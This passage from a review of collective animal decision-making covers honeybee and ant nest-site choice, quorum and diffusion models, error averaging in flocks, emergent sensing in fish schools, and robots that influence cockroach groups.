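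The match in sizes is weak evidence that the monkeys influence each other. Each simulation began with a real subgroup, and at a high threshold most monkeys stayed where they were, so the sizes would remain realistic even with little or no influence. The values of ΔP are also hard to interpret. A subgroup typically lasts an hour and a half, so two monkeys together in one record are likely to be together in the next, whether or not either affects the other. Including each monkey's own previous presence in the calculation, as transfer entropy does, would reduce this problem.

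### How far one captive group can support general claims

The macaque studies of signals, power, joining rules, sparse coding and criticality all use the same observations from 1998. Any peculiarity of that group or that summer would affect them all, so their agreement is not replication. More data from the same group would help only up to a point. Daniels and colleagues note that relationships change over longer periods, so fights from different years would not reflect the same set of interactions.

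One macaque group is enough to show that subordination signals can be far more stable than fight outcomes, and that power scores based on these signals can predict behaviour during fights. It takes many groups to show that such a system is common or well adapted, or that groups tend to stay a certain distance from a critical point.

Captivity may also have shaped the results. Keepers fed the macaques, and a loser could not leave the compound. The keepers regularly removed young males to imitate their departure from wild groups, but that does not recreate an animal's choice to leave. DeDeo and colleagues expect memory of past fights to matter in the wild too, though food shortages and other pressures would make its effects harder to detect.

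The species matters as well. Pigtailed macaques have a signal that almost always goes from the weaker animal to the stronger, which makes power unusually easy to measure. In some other species, the dominant animal gives the signal, and Brush and colleagues consider such signals less reliable. Pigtailed macaques are also relatively conciliatory. DeDeo and colleagues propose that more aggressive primate societies, in which fights are more often deadly or split the group, follow rules closer to OR than to AND. Researchers could test this by recording every fight in a group of rhesus macaques, which are more prone to conflict, and running the same simulations.

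## How bees and ants choose a nest

Researchers can check how accurately a colony chooses a nest, which they can't do when macaques judge each other's strength. They build the sites, make one better than the rest, and count how often a colony moves into the wrong one. Most of the evidence comes from honeybee swarms and from *Temnothorax* ants, whose whole colonies live in hollow acorns or cracks in rocks.

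### How a swarm decides

In spring, several thousand honeybee workers leave their hive with the old queen and cluster nearby for a few days. Several hundred of the oldest bees scout for cavities. A scout that finds a suitable one returns and performs a waggle dance, in which the direction and length of a waggling run indicate where the site is. Bees that follow the dance may inspect the site and dance for it too.

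In *Nest-site selection in honey bees*, Seeley and Buhrman (2001) tested how well swarms choose a nest by offering them five boxes, one roomy and four merely acceptable. Swarms chose the best box in four of five trials. Random choice would match or beat that result less than 1% of the time. Scouts danced longer and faster for the best box.

A scout also dances less after each return trip, whatever the quality of the site, and eventually stops. Support for a site therefore dies out unless new scouts renew it. Suppose a scout's first dance has 90 waggling runs for a good site and 30 for a mediocre one, and each later dance has 15 fewer. She performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 runs for the good site and 30 + 15 = 45 for the mediocre one. The decline turns a threefold difference in the first dance into a sevenfold difference in total runs.

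In *Choosing a home* (2003), Seeley and Visscher watched four swarms choose between two boxes to test whether scouts know the choice is over when all the dancers advertise one site or when enough scouts have gathered at one site. Scouts began piping, a signal that prompts the other bees to warm up for flight, once 10 to 15 or more bees were at one box. Agreement among the dancers was neither necessary nor sufficient for piping to start.

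Seeley and Visscher then gave each of four swarms one trial with a single nest box and one with five identical boxes close together, which spread the scouts thinly among the boxes. Piping and take-off came much later with five boxes. This is stronger evidence for a quorum than the earlier observations, because the experimenters changed the number of bees at each box and left the rest of the process alone.

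### How an ant colony moves

When an ant colony's nest breaks, only a third of its workers ever organize the move by recruiting others, as Pratt, Mallon and colleagues found in *Quorum sensing, recruitment, and collective decision-making during colony emigration* (2002). A recruiter first leads tandem runs, in which a single follower walks behind her to the new site and can then assess it for herself. Once enough ants are inside the new site, recruiters switch to carrying nestmates, which moves ants about three times as fast.

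An ant takes about two minutes to judge whether a site has reached its quorum, according to *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality*. Pratt's *Behavioral mechanisms of collective nest-site choice by the ant Temnothorax curvispinosus* reports that the ant has to touch other ants to do so. It also reports that the quorum varies, because ants that start carrying nestmates straight away require a fuller nest than ants that have already led a few tandem runs.

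Colonies can choose the best of several sites even when many of the active ants visit only one (Pratt, Sumpter and colleagues, 2005, *An agent-based model of collective nest choice by the ant Temnothorax albipennis*). One explanation is that ants recruit sooner to better sites, so these fill faster and reach the quorum first. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* proposes a simpler rule, in which an ant recruits to any site that meets her own standard and otherwise keeps searching. If standards differ between ants, more ants accept a better site. The rule reproduces the choices of real colonies, but that does not prove that ants follow it.

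### The quorum response

In a quorum response, an animal's chance of doing something rises steeply with the number of others already doing it. *Quorum responses and consensus decision making* (2009) argues that such responses let a group agree on the best option and also adjust how fast it decides. Ward, Krause and Sumpter (2012), in *Quorum Decision-Making in Foraging Fish Shoals*, found them in sticklebacks that follow each other to food, and other experimenters have tested fish with replicas. A common formula for the response is

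P(x) = x^k / (x^k + T^k)

where x is the number already at an option, T is the number at which the probability is one half, and k sets the steepness. With T = 10:

| Ants at the site | Probability if k = 1 | Probability if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 33% | 6% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 67% | 94% |

Suppose site A has 12 ants, site B has 8, and equal numbers of undecided ants visit each. With k = 1, a visitor has a 55% chance of committing at A and a 44% chance at B. A therefore gains 55% of the new supporters, and its share of all supporters falls from its initial 60%. With k = 4, the chances are 67% and 29%, so A gains 70% of the new supporters and its share rises. A steeper response therefore speeds agreement, but it also amplifies a lead that arose by chance.

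A group can also reach agreement without steep responses. *Consensus Formation and Change are Enhanced by Neutrality* (Sontag, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that a group whose members can be neutral can form a consensus even if each member responds linearly and consults at most one other at a time.

The threshold T controls how much evidence the group requires. Suppose ten ants inspect each site independently, and each has an 80% chance of approving a good site and a 30% chance of approving a poor one. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the quorum is a sharp cut-off.

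| Approvals required | Poor site reaches quorum | Good site reaches quorum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | over 99% |
| 6 | 5% | 97% |
| 9 | 0.01% | 38% |

With a quorum of two, the colony will often move into the poor site if scouts find it first. It may also split between the two sites. With a quorum of nine, it usually rejects both and stays in its broken nest until more ants have looked. Six works well here, but the best number depends on how much harm each error does. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) shows that a simple majority is often not the best quorum, because accepting a bad option and rejecting a good one are different errors.

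Ants adjust this compromise between speed and accuracy to their circumstances. Franks and colleagues found that rock ants exposed to wind accept a smaller quorum, decide sooner and make more mistakes. Their later paper, *Speed versus accuracy in decision-making ants*, notes that the quorum both collects the judgements of many ants and triggers the switch from recruiting scouts to carrying the rest of the colony. Lowering it therefore speeds up both the decision and the move. In *A tunable algorithm for collective decision-making*, Pratt and Sumpter (2006) studied another ant species, comparing colonies that had lost their nest with colonies whose nest was intact. Both groups followed the same steps, but the ants changed how quickly they searched for sites and accepted them, favouring speed in a crisis and accuracy otherwise.

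### The diffusion model

The standard mathematical account of this trade-off comes from research on how people and monkeys choose between two options. In the diffusion model, x is the lead in evidence for the better option. It starts at 0 and changes by

dx = A dt + c dW

where A is the average rate at which evidence favours the better option, c is the strength of the noise, and dW is a random step with mean 0 and variance dt. The decision-maker picks the better option if x reaches a threshold z, and the worse one if x reaches −z. The error rate and the average decision time are

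Error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2Az/c²))

Decision time = (z/A) · tanh(Az/c²)

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. With c = 1 and time in minutes:

| Difference between options, A | Threshold, z | Error rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 27% | 23 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12% | 76 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2% | 193 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2% | 48 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 cuts errors by more than half, but decisions take over three times as long. Doubling the difference between the options makes decisions both faster and more accurate. The model is statistically optimal in the sense that, for evidence of this kind, no other procedure with the same error rate has a shorter average decision time.

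A brain has no single cell that stores x. In the Usher–McClelland model, two populations of neurons each gather evidence for one option, gradually lose it, and inhibit each other:

dy₁ = (I₁ − κy₁ − wy₂) dt + noise

dy₂ = (I₂ − κy₂ − wy₁) dt + noise

I₁ and I₂ are the incoming evidence, κ is the rate of loss and w the strength of inhibition. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in the lead:

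d(y₁ − y₂) = [(I₁ − I₂) − (κ − w)(y₁ − y₂)] dt + noise

If loss and inhibition are equal, the middle term disappears and the lead follows the diffusion model, with A = I₁ − I₂. If loss is stronger, old evidence has less and less effect. If inhibition is stronger, an early lead grows by itself and later evidence counts for less.

Marshall, Bogacz and colleagues argue in *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies* (2009) that insect colonies may make decisions in much the same way as brains. The scouts that support each site correspond to a population of neurons, and the quorum corresponds to the decision threshold. They show that a colony could approach the optimal procedure if the two groups of scouts compete directly.

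The general resemblance is well supported, since scouts for rival sites do accumulate until one group reaches a threshold. The claim that colonies choose optimally is stronger and needs particular assumptions. Hogan, Schlegel and colleagues note in *The statistical physics of decision-making in insect colonies* that it is crucial in the theory for scouts to switch directly from one site to the other, which researchers have to check in real colonies. The diffusion model also covers only two options and rewards choosing the better one however small the difference, whereas a colony may gain little from taking another day to distinguish two nearly equal homes.

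### How stop signals break a tie

Two equally good sites are a problem for a swarm, because it has only one queen and can't divide. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (2011), Seeley, Visscher and colleagues investigated how bees avoid a stalemate. A bee gives a stop signal by butting her head against a dancer while vibrating for about a fifth of a second. Foragers use the signal to discourage dances for dangerous food sources.

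The researchers first recorded 40 dancers on two swarms. Twenty-three of them received stop signals, and these bees stopped dancing an average of 36 seconds after the first signal. In 109 dances on three more swarms, the signals were concentrated near the end of the dance. This was true even of long dances, which would have had many signals midway through if signals merely became more common as a dance went on.

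The main experiment took place on an island without natural nest cavities. Two swarms, tested one at a time, chose between two identical boxes, and the researchers marked scouts with pink paint at one box and yellow at the other. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and 24 from scouts of their own. Once piping began, they received 185 and 210, close to the split expected if marked scouts signalled regardless of colour. Scouts therefore mainly inhibited their rivals during the choice and dancers in general afterwards. The later signals may help bring all the scouts back to the cluster before the swarm leaves.

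Two more swarms had only one box. While these swarms were choosing, 26% of their dancers received stop signals, compared with 66% in swarms with two boxes. This supports the idea that bees use the signal mainly against competing sites. Scouts probably weren't recognizing the paint, since bees also signaled to unmarked dancers in the earlier recordings. But the team did not deliver or block any signals, so the evidence that stop signals end dances for nest sites comes from timing.

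A model shows why targeting rivals matters. Let a and b be the fractions of scouts committed to sites A and B, and u the fraction that is uncommitted. In the version that *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* analyses, two sites of equal value v give

da/dt = vu + vau − a/v − σab

with the same equation for b after swapping the letters. The four terms stand for scouts that find A themselves, scouts that dancers recruit, scouts that lose interest, and scouts that give up after a stop signal from a supporter of B. The number σ is the strength of stop signaling. Subtracting the two equations gives

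d(a − b)/dt = (a − b)(vu − 1/v)

Stop signals remove scouts from both sides at the same rate, σab, so they don't directly change one side's lead over the other. They still decide the outcome, because they return scouts to the uncommitted pool, and a lead grows only if the uncommitted fraction, u, is greater than 1/v². When v = 2, this threshold is 25%. Without stop signals, the swarm settles with 46% of scouts on each side and only 8% uncommitted, so any lead shrinks. With σ = 5, an even split leaves 35% on each side and about 30% uncommitted, so a chance lead grows until one site wins.

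The tie breaks when σ exceeds

σ* = 4v³ / (v² − 1)²

for v greater than 1. The threshold is about 3.6 when v = 2 and 1.7 when v = 3. With the same amount of stop signaling, a swarm can therefore choose quickly between two excellent sites but stay undecided between two poor ones, which gives scouts time to find something better. *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees* (2017) calls this value-sensitive decision-making.

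Seeley and colleagues compared stop signaling with the mechanism assumed in the optimality argument, in which scouts switch directly from one site to another. With direct switching, even a tiny loss of interest among scouts leaves a swarm permanently deadlocked between equal sites, because whichever site gains a majority then loses more scouts to the other. Stop signals also fail to break the deadlock if scouts send them regardless of which site the recipient supports. The mechanism observed in bees is therefore better at breaking ties than the one theorists showed to be optimal, so one can't credit bees with both the tie-breaking and the optimality.

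Both models assume two sites. Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2016) found in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees* that the dynamics change when there are more than two. The most important quantity then becomes how scouts divide their time between finding sites and signaling about them, rather than the strength of stop signals alone.

### Colonies against single ants

Researchers can give a lone ant the same choice as her colony, which they cannot do with a neuron and its brain. In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki et al. (2013) had *Temnothorax* colonies and isolated workers choose the better of two nest sites, and varied how much the sites differed. Colonies chose the better site more often than single ants when the difference was small, but single ants did better when it was large.

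In the researchers' model, positive feedback explains both results. When sites are hard to tell apart, each ant's judgement is only slightly better than chance, but many such judgements together give the better site a small advantage, which recruitment amplifies. When the difference is obvious, an ant that visits both sites can identify the better one alone. A colony can still choose the poorer site if several ants find it early and recruitment pushes it past the quorum before the better site gets there.

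Colonies also avoid some errors that single ants make. One is the decoy effect, in which an inferior third option changes the preference between two others. Ants like dark nests with narrow entrances. Suppose site A is darker and site B has a narrower entrance. A third site, as dark as A but with an even wider entrance, is worse than A and should not affect the choice between A and B. But an animal that compares all three may favour A because it looks better next to the third site. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes the same error in honeybees and hummingbirds choosing nectar.

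Another error is choice overload, in which more options lead to worse decisions. In *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2012) offered ants either two sites or eight, half of them good and half bad. Lone ants chose much worse with eight, while colonies did about equally well with either number. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* summarizes the research on both errors, reporting that individual ants are susceptible to decoys and overload but colonies are not.

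A likely reason is that a colony divides the work. If most ants assess only one or two sites, few of them see both the decoy and the site it resembles, and none has to keep eight sites in mind. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* points out that a simple rule for accepting or rejecting each site reproduces the colony's behaviour without any ant comparing sites. The colony as a whole still compares them, through which site fills with ants first.

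Decision times support this account over a simple diffusion model of the colony. In that model, decisions take longest when the options are equal, averaging z²/c², or 100 minutes with the earlier threshold of 10. Lone ants take longer when two nests are similar, but colonies decide faster when the nests are similar. A race between separate groups of recruits would produce the colony's pattern if both nests are good. For example, if each site alone takes an exponentially distributed time averaging 10 hours to reach its quorum, the first of two such sites reaches it in 5 hours on average.

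Single ants can compare sites, however. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* found further evidence that they do, contrary to the view that ants lost this ability by living in colonies. It suggests that direct comparison may help a colony reunite after it has split between two sites. It also cautions that workers rarely decide alone in nature and did not evolve to do so. An isolated ant's errors therefore show what the colony's organization prevents, but they may exaggerate how badly the same ant would judge sites during an ordinary move.

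## How groups pool errors and sense what no member can

An ant colony can choose between similar nests better than a single ant can. Similarly, animals that travel together may find their way better by averaging out their errors, which biologists call the many-wrongs effect. *Collective animal navigation and migratory culture* (Berdahl, Kao and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to the 1960s, when researchers suggested that a school of fish might swim in the average of its members' preferred directions.

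### Why averaging helps, and where it stops

Suppose each of N animals estimates the direction of home with an error eᵢ. Over many journeys the errors average zero, and their typical size (the standard deviation) is σ, so each has variance σ². If the group takes the average direction, its error is (1/N) Σ eᵢ. The variance of the group's error is the sum of the variances of the animals' errors and the covariances of every ordered pair of different animals' errors, divided by N².

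If the errors are independent, the covariances are zero and the variance of the group's average is Nσ²/N² = σ²/N, so the group's typical error is σ/√N. For 100 animals with a typical error of 30 degrees each, that is 3 degrees.

Errors are related when they have a common source, as with birds in the same wind or, possibly, copies of one AI model. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds ρσ² to the sum:

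Variance = (1/N²) · [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] = σ² · [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

With ρ = 0.2, the average of the 100 animals has a variance of 900 × (0.008 + 0.2) = 187 and a typical error of 13.7 degrees, about the same as for five independent animals. Adding more animals hardly helps, because only the first term shrinks as N grows. The typical error cannot fall below σ√ρ, which is 13.4 degrees here.

| Animals | Error if ρ = 0 | Error if ρ = 0.05 | Error if ρ = 0.2 |
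|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30° | 30° | 30° |
| 10 | 9.5° | 11.4° | 15.9° |
| 100 | 3.0° | 7.3° | 13.7° |
| 1,000 | 0.9° | 6.8° | 13.4° |

Averaging can't remove a constant bias either. If every animal's compass reads 10 degrees too far east on every journey, the group's average will be off by the same 10 degrees.

### Tests on flocks

Morford, Lewin and colleagues (2026), in *The wisdom of crowds emerges in flocks of thousands of migrating songbirds*, used weather radar to follow 13,577 flocks of swallows and martins as they left their roosts around the Great Lakes. Most flocks contained 1,000 to 10,000 birds. The researchers took the average direction of all the flocks, roughly south-east, as the correct one, and measured how far each flock deviated from it. The spread of directions was 82 degrees among the smallest quarter of flocks and 70 degrees among the largest. Larger flocks still deviated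 less after the researchers allowed for wind and season, and when they looked only at late-season flocks, which were nearly all tree swallows.

The correlation between flock size and error was real but small (−0.067), so size accounts for less than half a percent of the variation. Independent errors would almost vanish in the average of 1,000 birds, so they can't explain a remaining spread this large. Most of it must come from something that members of a flock share, or from flocks trying to go different ways, since the birds use these roosts before migration as well as during it. Wind could have caused a shared error, but removing its effect strengthened the correlation only to −0.073, a difference that could be due to chance. Morford and colleagues accept that they can't exclude explanations other than averaging. For example, a larger flock is also more likely to contain a bird that knows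 the way.

Experiments disagree about whether homing pigeons choose a more accurate direction in flocks. For *Collective Decision-Making in Homing Pigeons*, Santos, Przybyzin and colleagues (2016) released flocks of 2, 5, 10 and 20 birds from unfamiliar sites and recorded the direction in which each flock disappeared. Larger flocks circled for much longer before they set off, but their directions were no more accurate. With only nine or ten releases per flock size, the experiment could have missed a modest gain. But if the flocks had averaged out independent errors, their error would have shrunk by about two-thirds between 2 birds and 20, which would have been hard to miss. Two earlier studies also found flocks no more accurate than single birds, while a third found that flocks' directions were less scattered. Berdahl and colleagues consider the direction of disappearance a cruder measure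 than GPS tracks of the whole journey.

Sasaki, Masuda and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical test of the many-wrongs hypothesis reveals weighted averaging of individual routes*, released each pigeon alone 22 times, until it had settled on its own route home, and then released the birds in flocks of two, four or eight. Larger flocks flew more direct routes, but flocks of four and eight flew less directly than they would have by taking the plain average of their members' routes. The flocks pooled their members' information but gave the most weight to birds that had kept most faithfully to their own routes when alone, although those routes were not reliably better.

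Averaging can also improve a route over several generations of birds. In a 2017 experiment, an experienced pigeon flew home 12 times with a naive one, which then became the experienced partner of the next naive bird. After five generations, the straight line home was 92% as long as the route the birds flew, compared with 83% for birds that always flew alone. *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons* (Banerjee, Francisco and Kao, 2026) simulates seven ways two birds might combine their routes. Giving both routes equal weight, which doesn't require either bird to judge which route is better, reproduced the improvement well. Always adopting the better bird's route fitted equally well, but *Naïve individuals promote collective exploration in homing pigeons* (Valentini, Pavlic and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence against that rule. It calculates transfer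 entropy in both directions and finds that each bird influenced the other and that the two repeatedly swapped the lead.

People also benefit from moving in groups only under some conditions. *Wayfinding as a Social Activity* describes an experiment in which groups of 2 to 10 people were told to stay together as they walked towards hidden targets in a circular arena. Groups did better than individuals only at certain group sizes and levels of initial error.

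### How a school finds shade

The many-wrongs effect requires each animal to have at least a rough idea of the right direction. In emergent sensing, a group finds a direction that none of its members can detect. For example, a school of fish can tell which way the water gets darker, even if each fish senses only the brightness around it, because the fish are in different places.

*Collective Sensing*, from the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior, describes the first experimental test of this idea, published by Andrew Berdahl, Couzin and colleagues in 2013. Golden shiners prefer shade, so the researchers projected a moving dark patch into a tank, along with smaller ones that came and went. Down To Earth's *New algorithm shows how group size affects animals' response to environmental changes* reports that the researchers tested single fish and schools of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256, and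 filmed them in infrared light, which shiners can't see. Larger schools were much better at staying in the shade. The fish's movements depended strongly on their neighbours' positions and hardly at all on the direction in which the light faded.

The school finds the dark patch because each shiner swims more slowly in dark water than in bright water and turns towards its neighbours. When a school passes along the edge of a dark patch, the fish on the shaded side slow down. The fish stay together because they are attracted to each other, so the whole school turns towards the slower side. In TIME's *Smart Fish*, Berdahl compares this to a Segway, which turns left when its left wheel is slower. Slow fish also bunch together, and their companions turn towards the bunch.

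The comparison suggests why larger schools might perform better. Suppose a school is 1 metre wide, with one side swimming at 12 centimetres per second and the other at 8. The difference of 4 centimetres per second turns the school by 0.04 radians, or 2.3 degrees, each second. In a school a tenth as wide, the light would produce a difference of only 0.4 centimetres per second. That would turn the school at the same rate because its sides are closer together, but a chance difference of 1 centimetre per second between two fish would easily outweigh it. This agrees with the University of Bristol's *The effective collective*, which reports that performance improved once schools spanned a large enough area.

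A later experiment confirmed the mechanism but not the effect of group size. *Collective gradient sensing in fish schools* (Puckett, Pokhrel and Giannini, 2018) tested schools of 16 to 128 shiners. The fish again responded to their neighbours and not detectably to the gradient, but large schools found shade no better than small ones. Puckett and colleagues point out that their fish were slightly larger than those in the earlier experiment, and that a big school can't fit inside the dark patch. The lack of space could explain the results for schools of 128, which did about as well as their area allowed, but smaller schools could have done better. The experiment also tested no schools smaller than 16, where much of the gain might occur.

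Puckett and colleagues repeated the test with rummy-nose tetras, which outperformed the shiners. Tetras turned towards darker water on their own, so their schools needed emergent sensing less. A school's success at finding shade is therefore evidence of emergent sensing only if researchers also measure what each fish responds to.

### How emergent sensing could evolve

A fish that helps its school find food also helps its competitors, so it is not obvious why natural selection would favour the shiners' habits. Hein, Rosenthal and colleagues (2015) investigated this in *The evolution of distributed sensing and collective computation in animal populations*, using simulated animals based on shiners. Each animal inherited its speed where there was no food, how much it slowed down as food increased, and the distance at which it responded to others. It could not turn in response to food. An animal's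 fitness was the average amount of food at the places it had been, and fitter animals left more offspring, whose traits mutated slightly.

Populations quickly evolved moderate speeds and attraction to neighbours. Their average fitness was more than five times that of populations that could not evolve attraction. A single social animal could invade a population of asocial ones. Asocial animals that slow down near food accumulate there, so a mutant that swims towards the crowd eats better. The mutant benefits at once, even without any advantage to the group. As more animals become social, the population can follow moving patches of food.

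The advantage may be smaller in nature, because an animal's fitness in the model depended on how much food was present and not on how many others were eating it. The simulations show that selection on individuals can produce emergent sensing, but they don't show that shiners evolved it this way.

### Informed minorities and uninformed members

Sometimes a few members do know the way. In 2005, Couzin and colleagues used simulations to show that they can steer the rest without signalling and without anyone recognizing them as informed. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that at each step, uninformed animals adopt the group's average heading, while informed ones turn a fraction w of the way from that average towards the target. If a fraction f of the group is informed, the average heading's deviation D from the target changes to

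D_next = (1 − f·w) · D

With 5% of the group informed and w = 0.2, the deviation shrinks by only 1% per step, but it halves in 69 steps because no animal pulls the other way. Random errors limit the group's accuracy. If each animal's heading also has an independent error of size σ at every step, the group's deviation settles at about σ/√(2nw), where n is the number of informed animals. With σ = 30 degrees, that is about 21 degrees for five informed animals and about 11 for 20. The formula does not include group size, so a larger group needs a smaller proportion of informed members for the same accuracy, although it turns more slowly.

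Berdahl and colleagues report that in more realistic models, leadership becomes effective quite abruptly as the number of informed animals rises. In a flying honeybee swarm, about 5% of the bees know where the new nest is, and they guide the others by repeatedly streaking through the swarm toward the nest. Leadership also explains why some groups gain nothing from size. Reintroduced whooping cranes migrated more accurately when the oldest bird in the group was older, but larger groups did not migrate more accurately.

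When informed animals disagree, uninformed members can keep an opinionated minority from overruling the majority, as Couzin and colleagues showed in 2011 in simulations and experiments with shiners. One explanation is that a fish can see which way its neighbours are heading but not how strongly they prefer that direction. Suppose five fish insist on going left and six mildly prefer right. The six may give way because they are readier to follow. If ten uninformed fish join, they see slightly more neighbours heading right than left, and once most of them go right, the five stubborn fish are heavily outnumbered.

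Colombo, Eyrea Irazú and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making*, propose that uninformed members also help a group hold on to a compromise. In their model, each member's heading behaves like a compass needle with inertia and friction, and neighbours pull each other's headings together. Informed members favour one of two directions, while uninformed members have no preference but add friction. The group has two close-knit halves joined by a few links, and the informed members in one half favour a different direction from those in the other.

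When the leaders' two directions are close, the group settles on a heading between them. As the angle between the directions widens, the links have to hold together halves that are pulling apart. The pull between two members is strongest when their headings differ by 90 degrees, so a few links can hold the halves together only up to a certain angle. Beyond that angle, the compromise disappears abruptly, and each half can turn towards its own leaders' direction.

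Friction does not change that angle, but it slows the break-up. If the disagreement keeps growing during the break-up, it reaches a wider angle before the group visibly splits. The extra angle grows as (vΓ)^(2/3), where v is how fast the disagreement grows and Γ is the friction, so eight times the friction gives four times the extra angle. Uninformed members can therefore prolong a compromise, but they can't make it last once the disagreement is too wide.

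The evidence for this mechanism is thin. Colombo and colleagues reanalysed ten trials in which 100 small robots chose between two identical sites, and counted robots as uninformed when they were not signalling for either site. The trials differed most at about the time a typical swarm was choosing a site, which is consistent with a slow passage through an unstable state. Other mechanisms could produce the same pattern, and they call the data supportive but not decisive. A stronger test would vary the number of uninformed robots and measure how long a compromise lasts.

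### When a small group is more accurate

Shared errors limit what a large group gains from averaging. When animals vote between two options, shared errors can even make a large group less accurate than a small one. *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (Kao and Couzin, 2014) models a group with two cues. Animals sample the first cue independently, as with a faint local smell, and it is right with probability r_L. The second cue is the same for every animal, like a landmark that all can see, and is right with probability r_H. Each animal follows the independent cue with probability p and the shared one otherwise, and the majority decides.

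Suppose r_L = 0.7, r_H = 0.6 and p = 0.6. When the shared cue is right, each animal votes correctly with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.82. When it is wrong, the probability is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A larger group makes the majority more likely to be right in the first case and less likely in the second. The group's overall accuracy is 60% of the majority's accuracy in the first case plus 40% of its accuracy in the second.

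| Animals | Majority right when shared cue is right | Majority right when shared cue is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 42% | 66% |
| 3 | 91% | 38% | 70% |
| 7 | 98% | 33% | 72% |
| 21 | over 99% | 23% | 69% |
| 101 | over 99% | 5% | 62% |

The best group has seven members. A very large group is right only 60% of the time, which is as often as the shared cue, even though most of its members ignore that cue. In a small group, chance sometimes gives the majority to animals with correct independent information. In a large group, this almost never happens unless such animals make up more than half the group on average, which requires

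p · r_L > 1/2, or p > 1/(2r_L)

In the example, p would have to exceed 0.71. Above that value, accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows.

How often large groups are best depends on how animals choose between cues. Large groups are best in 50% of the environments that Kao and Couzin consider if animals always use the more reliable cue, 18% if they use each cue in proportion to its reliability, and none if they choose cues at random. The percentages are calculated as if all combinations of reliabilities between 0.5 and 1 were equally common, which may not be true in nature. Small groups may also be only modestly better than a lone animal, as in the example.

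The result also depends on a simple vote in which every animal counts equally. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* argues that a large group divided into subgroups can behave like a smaller one, which helps when a shared cue would otherwise dominate. *The wisdom of stalemates* finds that groups whose members exchange opinions until they agree are considerably more accurate than groups that count first votes, especially when some information is shared.

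Animals might also learn to rely less on the shared cue. In a model by Kao, Miller and colleagues (2014), animals that learn while deciding as a group adjust to correlations between their observations without having to detect them directly. They reach nearly the best possible accuracy. If the 101 animals in the example learned to use only the independent cue, their majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

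## Decoys, removals and other experiments on groups

Most of the evidence so far comes from watching groups, and a recording can rarely exclude a common cause. Suppose a hawk passes over two starlings, A and B, in one minute out of ten, and both dive each time. In the recording, B dives whenever A dives and never otherwise. If an experimenter could make A dive in minutes picked by a coin toss, B would dive in only 10% of those minutes, its usual rate. If B were copying A, it would dive in all of them.

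In the recording, the probability that B dives given that A dives is 100%, which statisticians write as P(B dives | A dives). In the experiment it is 10%, written as P(B dives | do(A dives)), where "do" means that someone set A's behaviour from outside. Causation entropy can account for the hawk only if someone recorded it. Using a coin toss to decide when A dives also controls for causes that nobody knows about, because those dives do not depend on them.

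An intervention can introduce a new common cause. If the experimenter has to approach the birds to make A dive, B may flee from the experimenter. Researchers therefore need a control that repeats the procedure without the social cue. A positive result shows that A can influence B, but not that it often does so in nature.

What an experiment can show depends on what the researchers change and which comparison they make. A group member is redundant if others can take over its role.

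| Intervention | Comparison | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Add a decoy | The same decoy without the cue that makes it a companion | Whether the decoy influences the others |
| Remove one member | The intact group | Whether that member is redundant |
| Remove all who fill a role | Removal of as many similar members without the role | Whether the outcome depends on the role |
| Push the whole group | The same group without a push | How strongly the group responds |

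### Robots among cockroaches

Cockroaches prefer to rest in the dark and stay longer where others are resting. In *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices*, Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007) tested whether a few robots could change where a group settles. They put either 16 cockroaches, or 12 cockroaches and four robots, into an arena 1 metre across with two shelters, and recorded them for three hours.

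The robots moved on their own and responded to the insects. Each took up about twice the area of a cockroach and was shaped differently, so the researchers relied on scent to make the robots resemble cockroaches. They wrapped each robot in filter paper carrying substances from the body surface of male cockroaches, at the natural concentration. Cockroaches that met outside the shelters stayed in contact for 9.5 seconds on average. A cockroach stayed with a scented robot for 7.5 seconds but with an unscented one for only 2.5, so the robot's size and movement alone were not enough to hold it as long.

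Four robots can matter because cockroaches that settle make others more likely to stay. A cockroach alone under a fairly light shelter had a 6.6% chance of leaving in any second, which means an average stay of about 15 seconds. With six cockroaches there, the chance fell to 0.3%, and the average stay rose to more than five minutes. The researchers described the chance of leaving as

Q = θ / (1 + ρ · ((x + βr)/S)²)

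where x and r are the numbers of cockroaches and robots under the shelter, S is the number of cockroaches it can hold, and ρ is the strength of the social effect. The rate θ is higher for lighter shelters, and β is how much one robot counts relative to one cockroach. The robots followed a formula of the same form.

When both shelters were equally dark, groups of only cockroaches clearly chose one of them in 20 of 30 trials, and mixed groups of cockroaches and robots did so in 28 of 30. The robots were therefore not exact substitutes for cockroaches.

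The researchers then made one shelter lighter and programmed the robots to prefer it. In trials with a clear choice, groups of only cockroaches chose the lighter shelter 27% of the time, and mixed groups chose it 61%. In the other 39% of mixed-group trials, the robots ended up in the dark shelter with the cockroaches. The cockroaches therefore influenced the robots too, which would not have happened if the robots had simply been bait.

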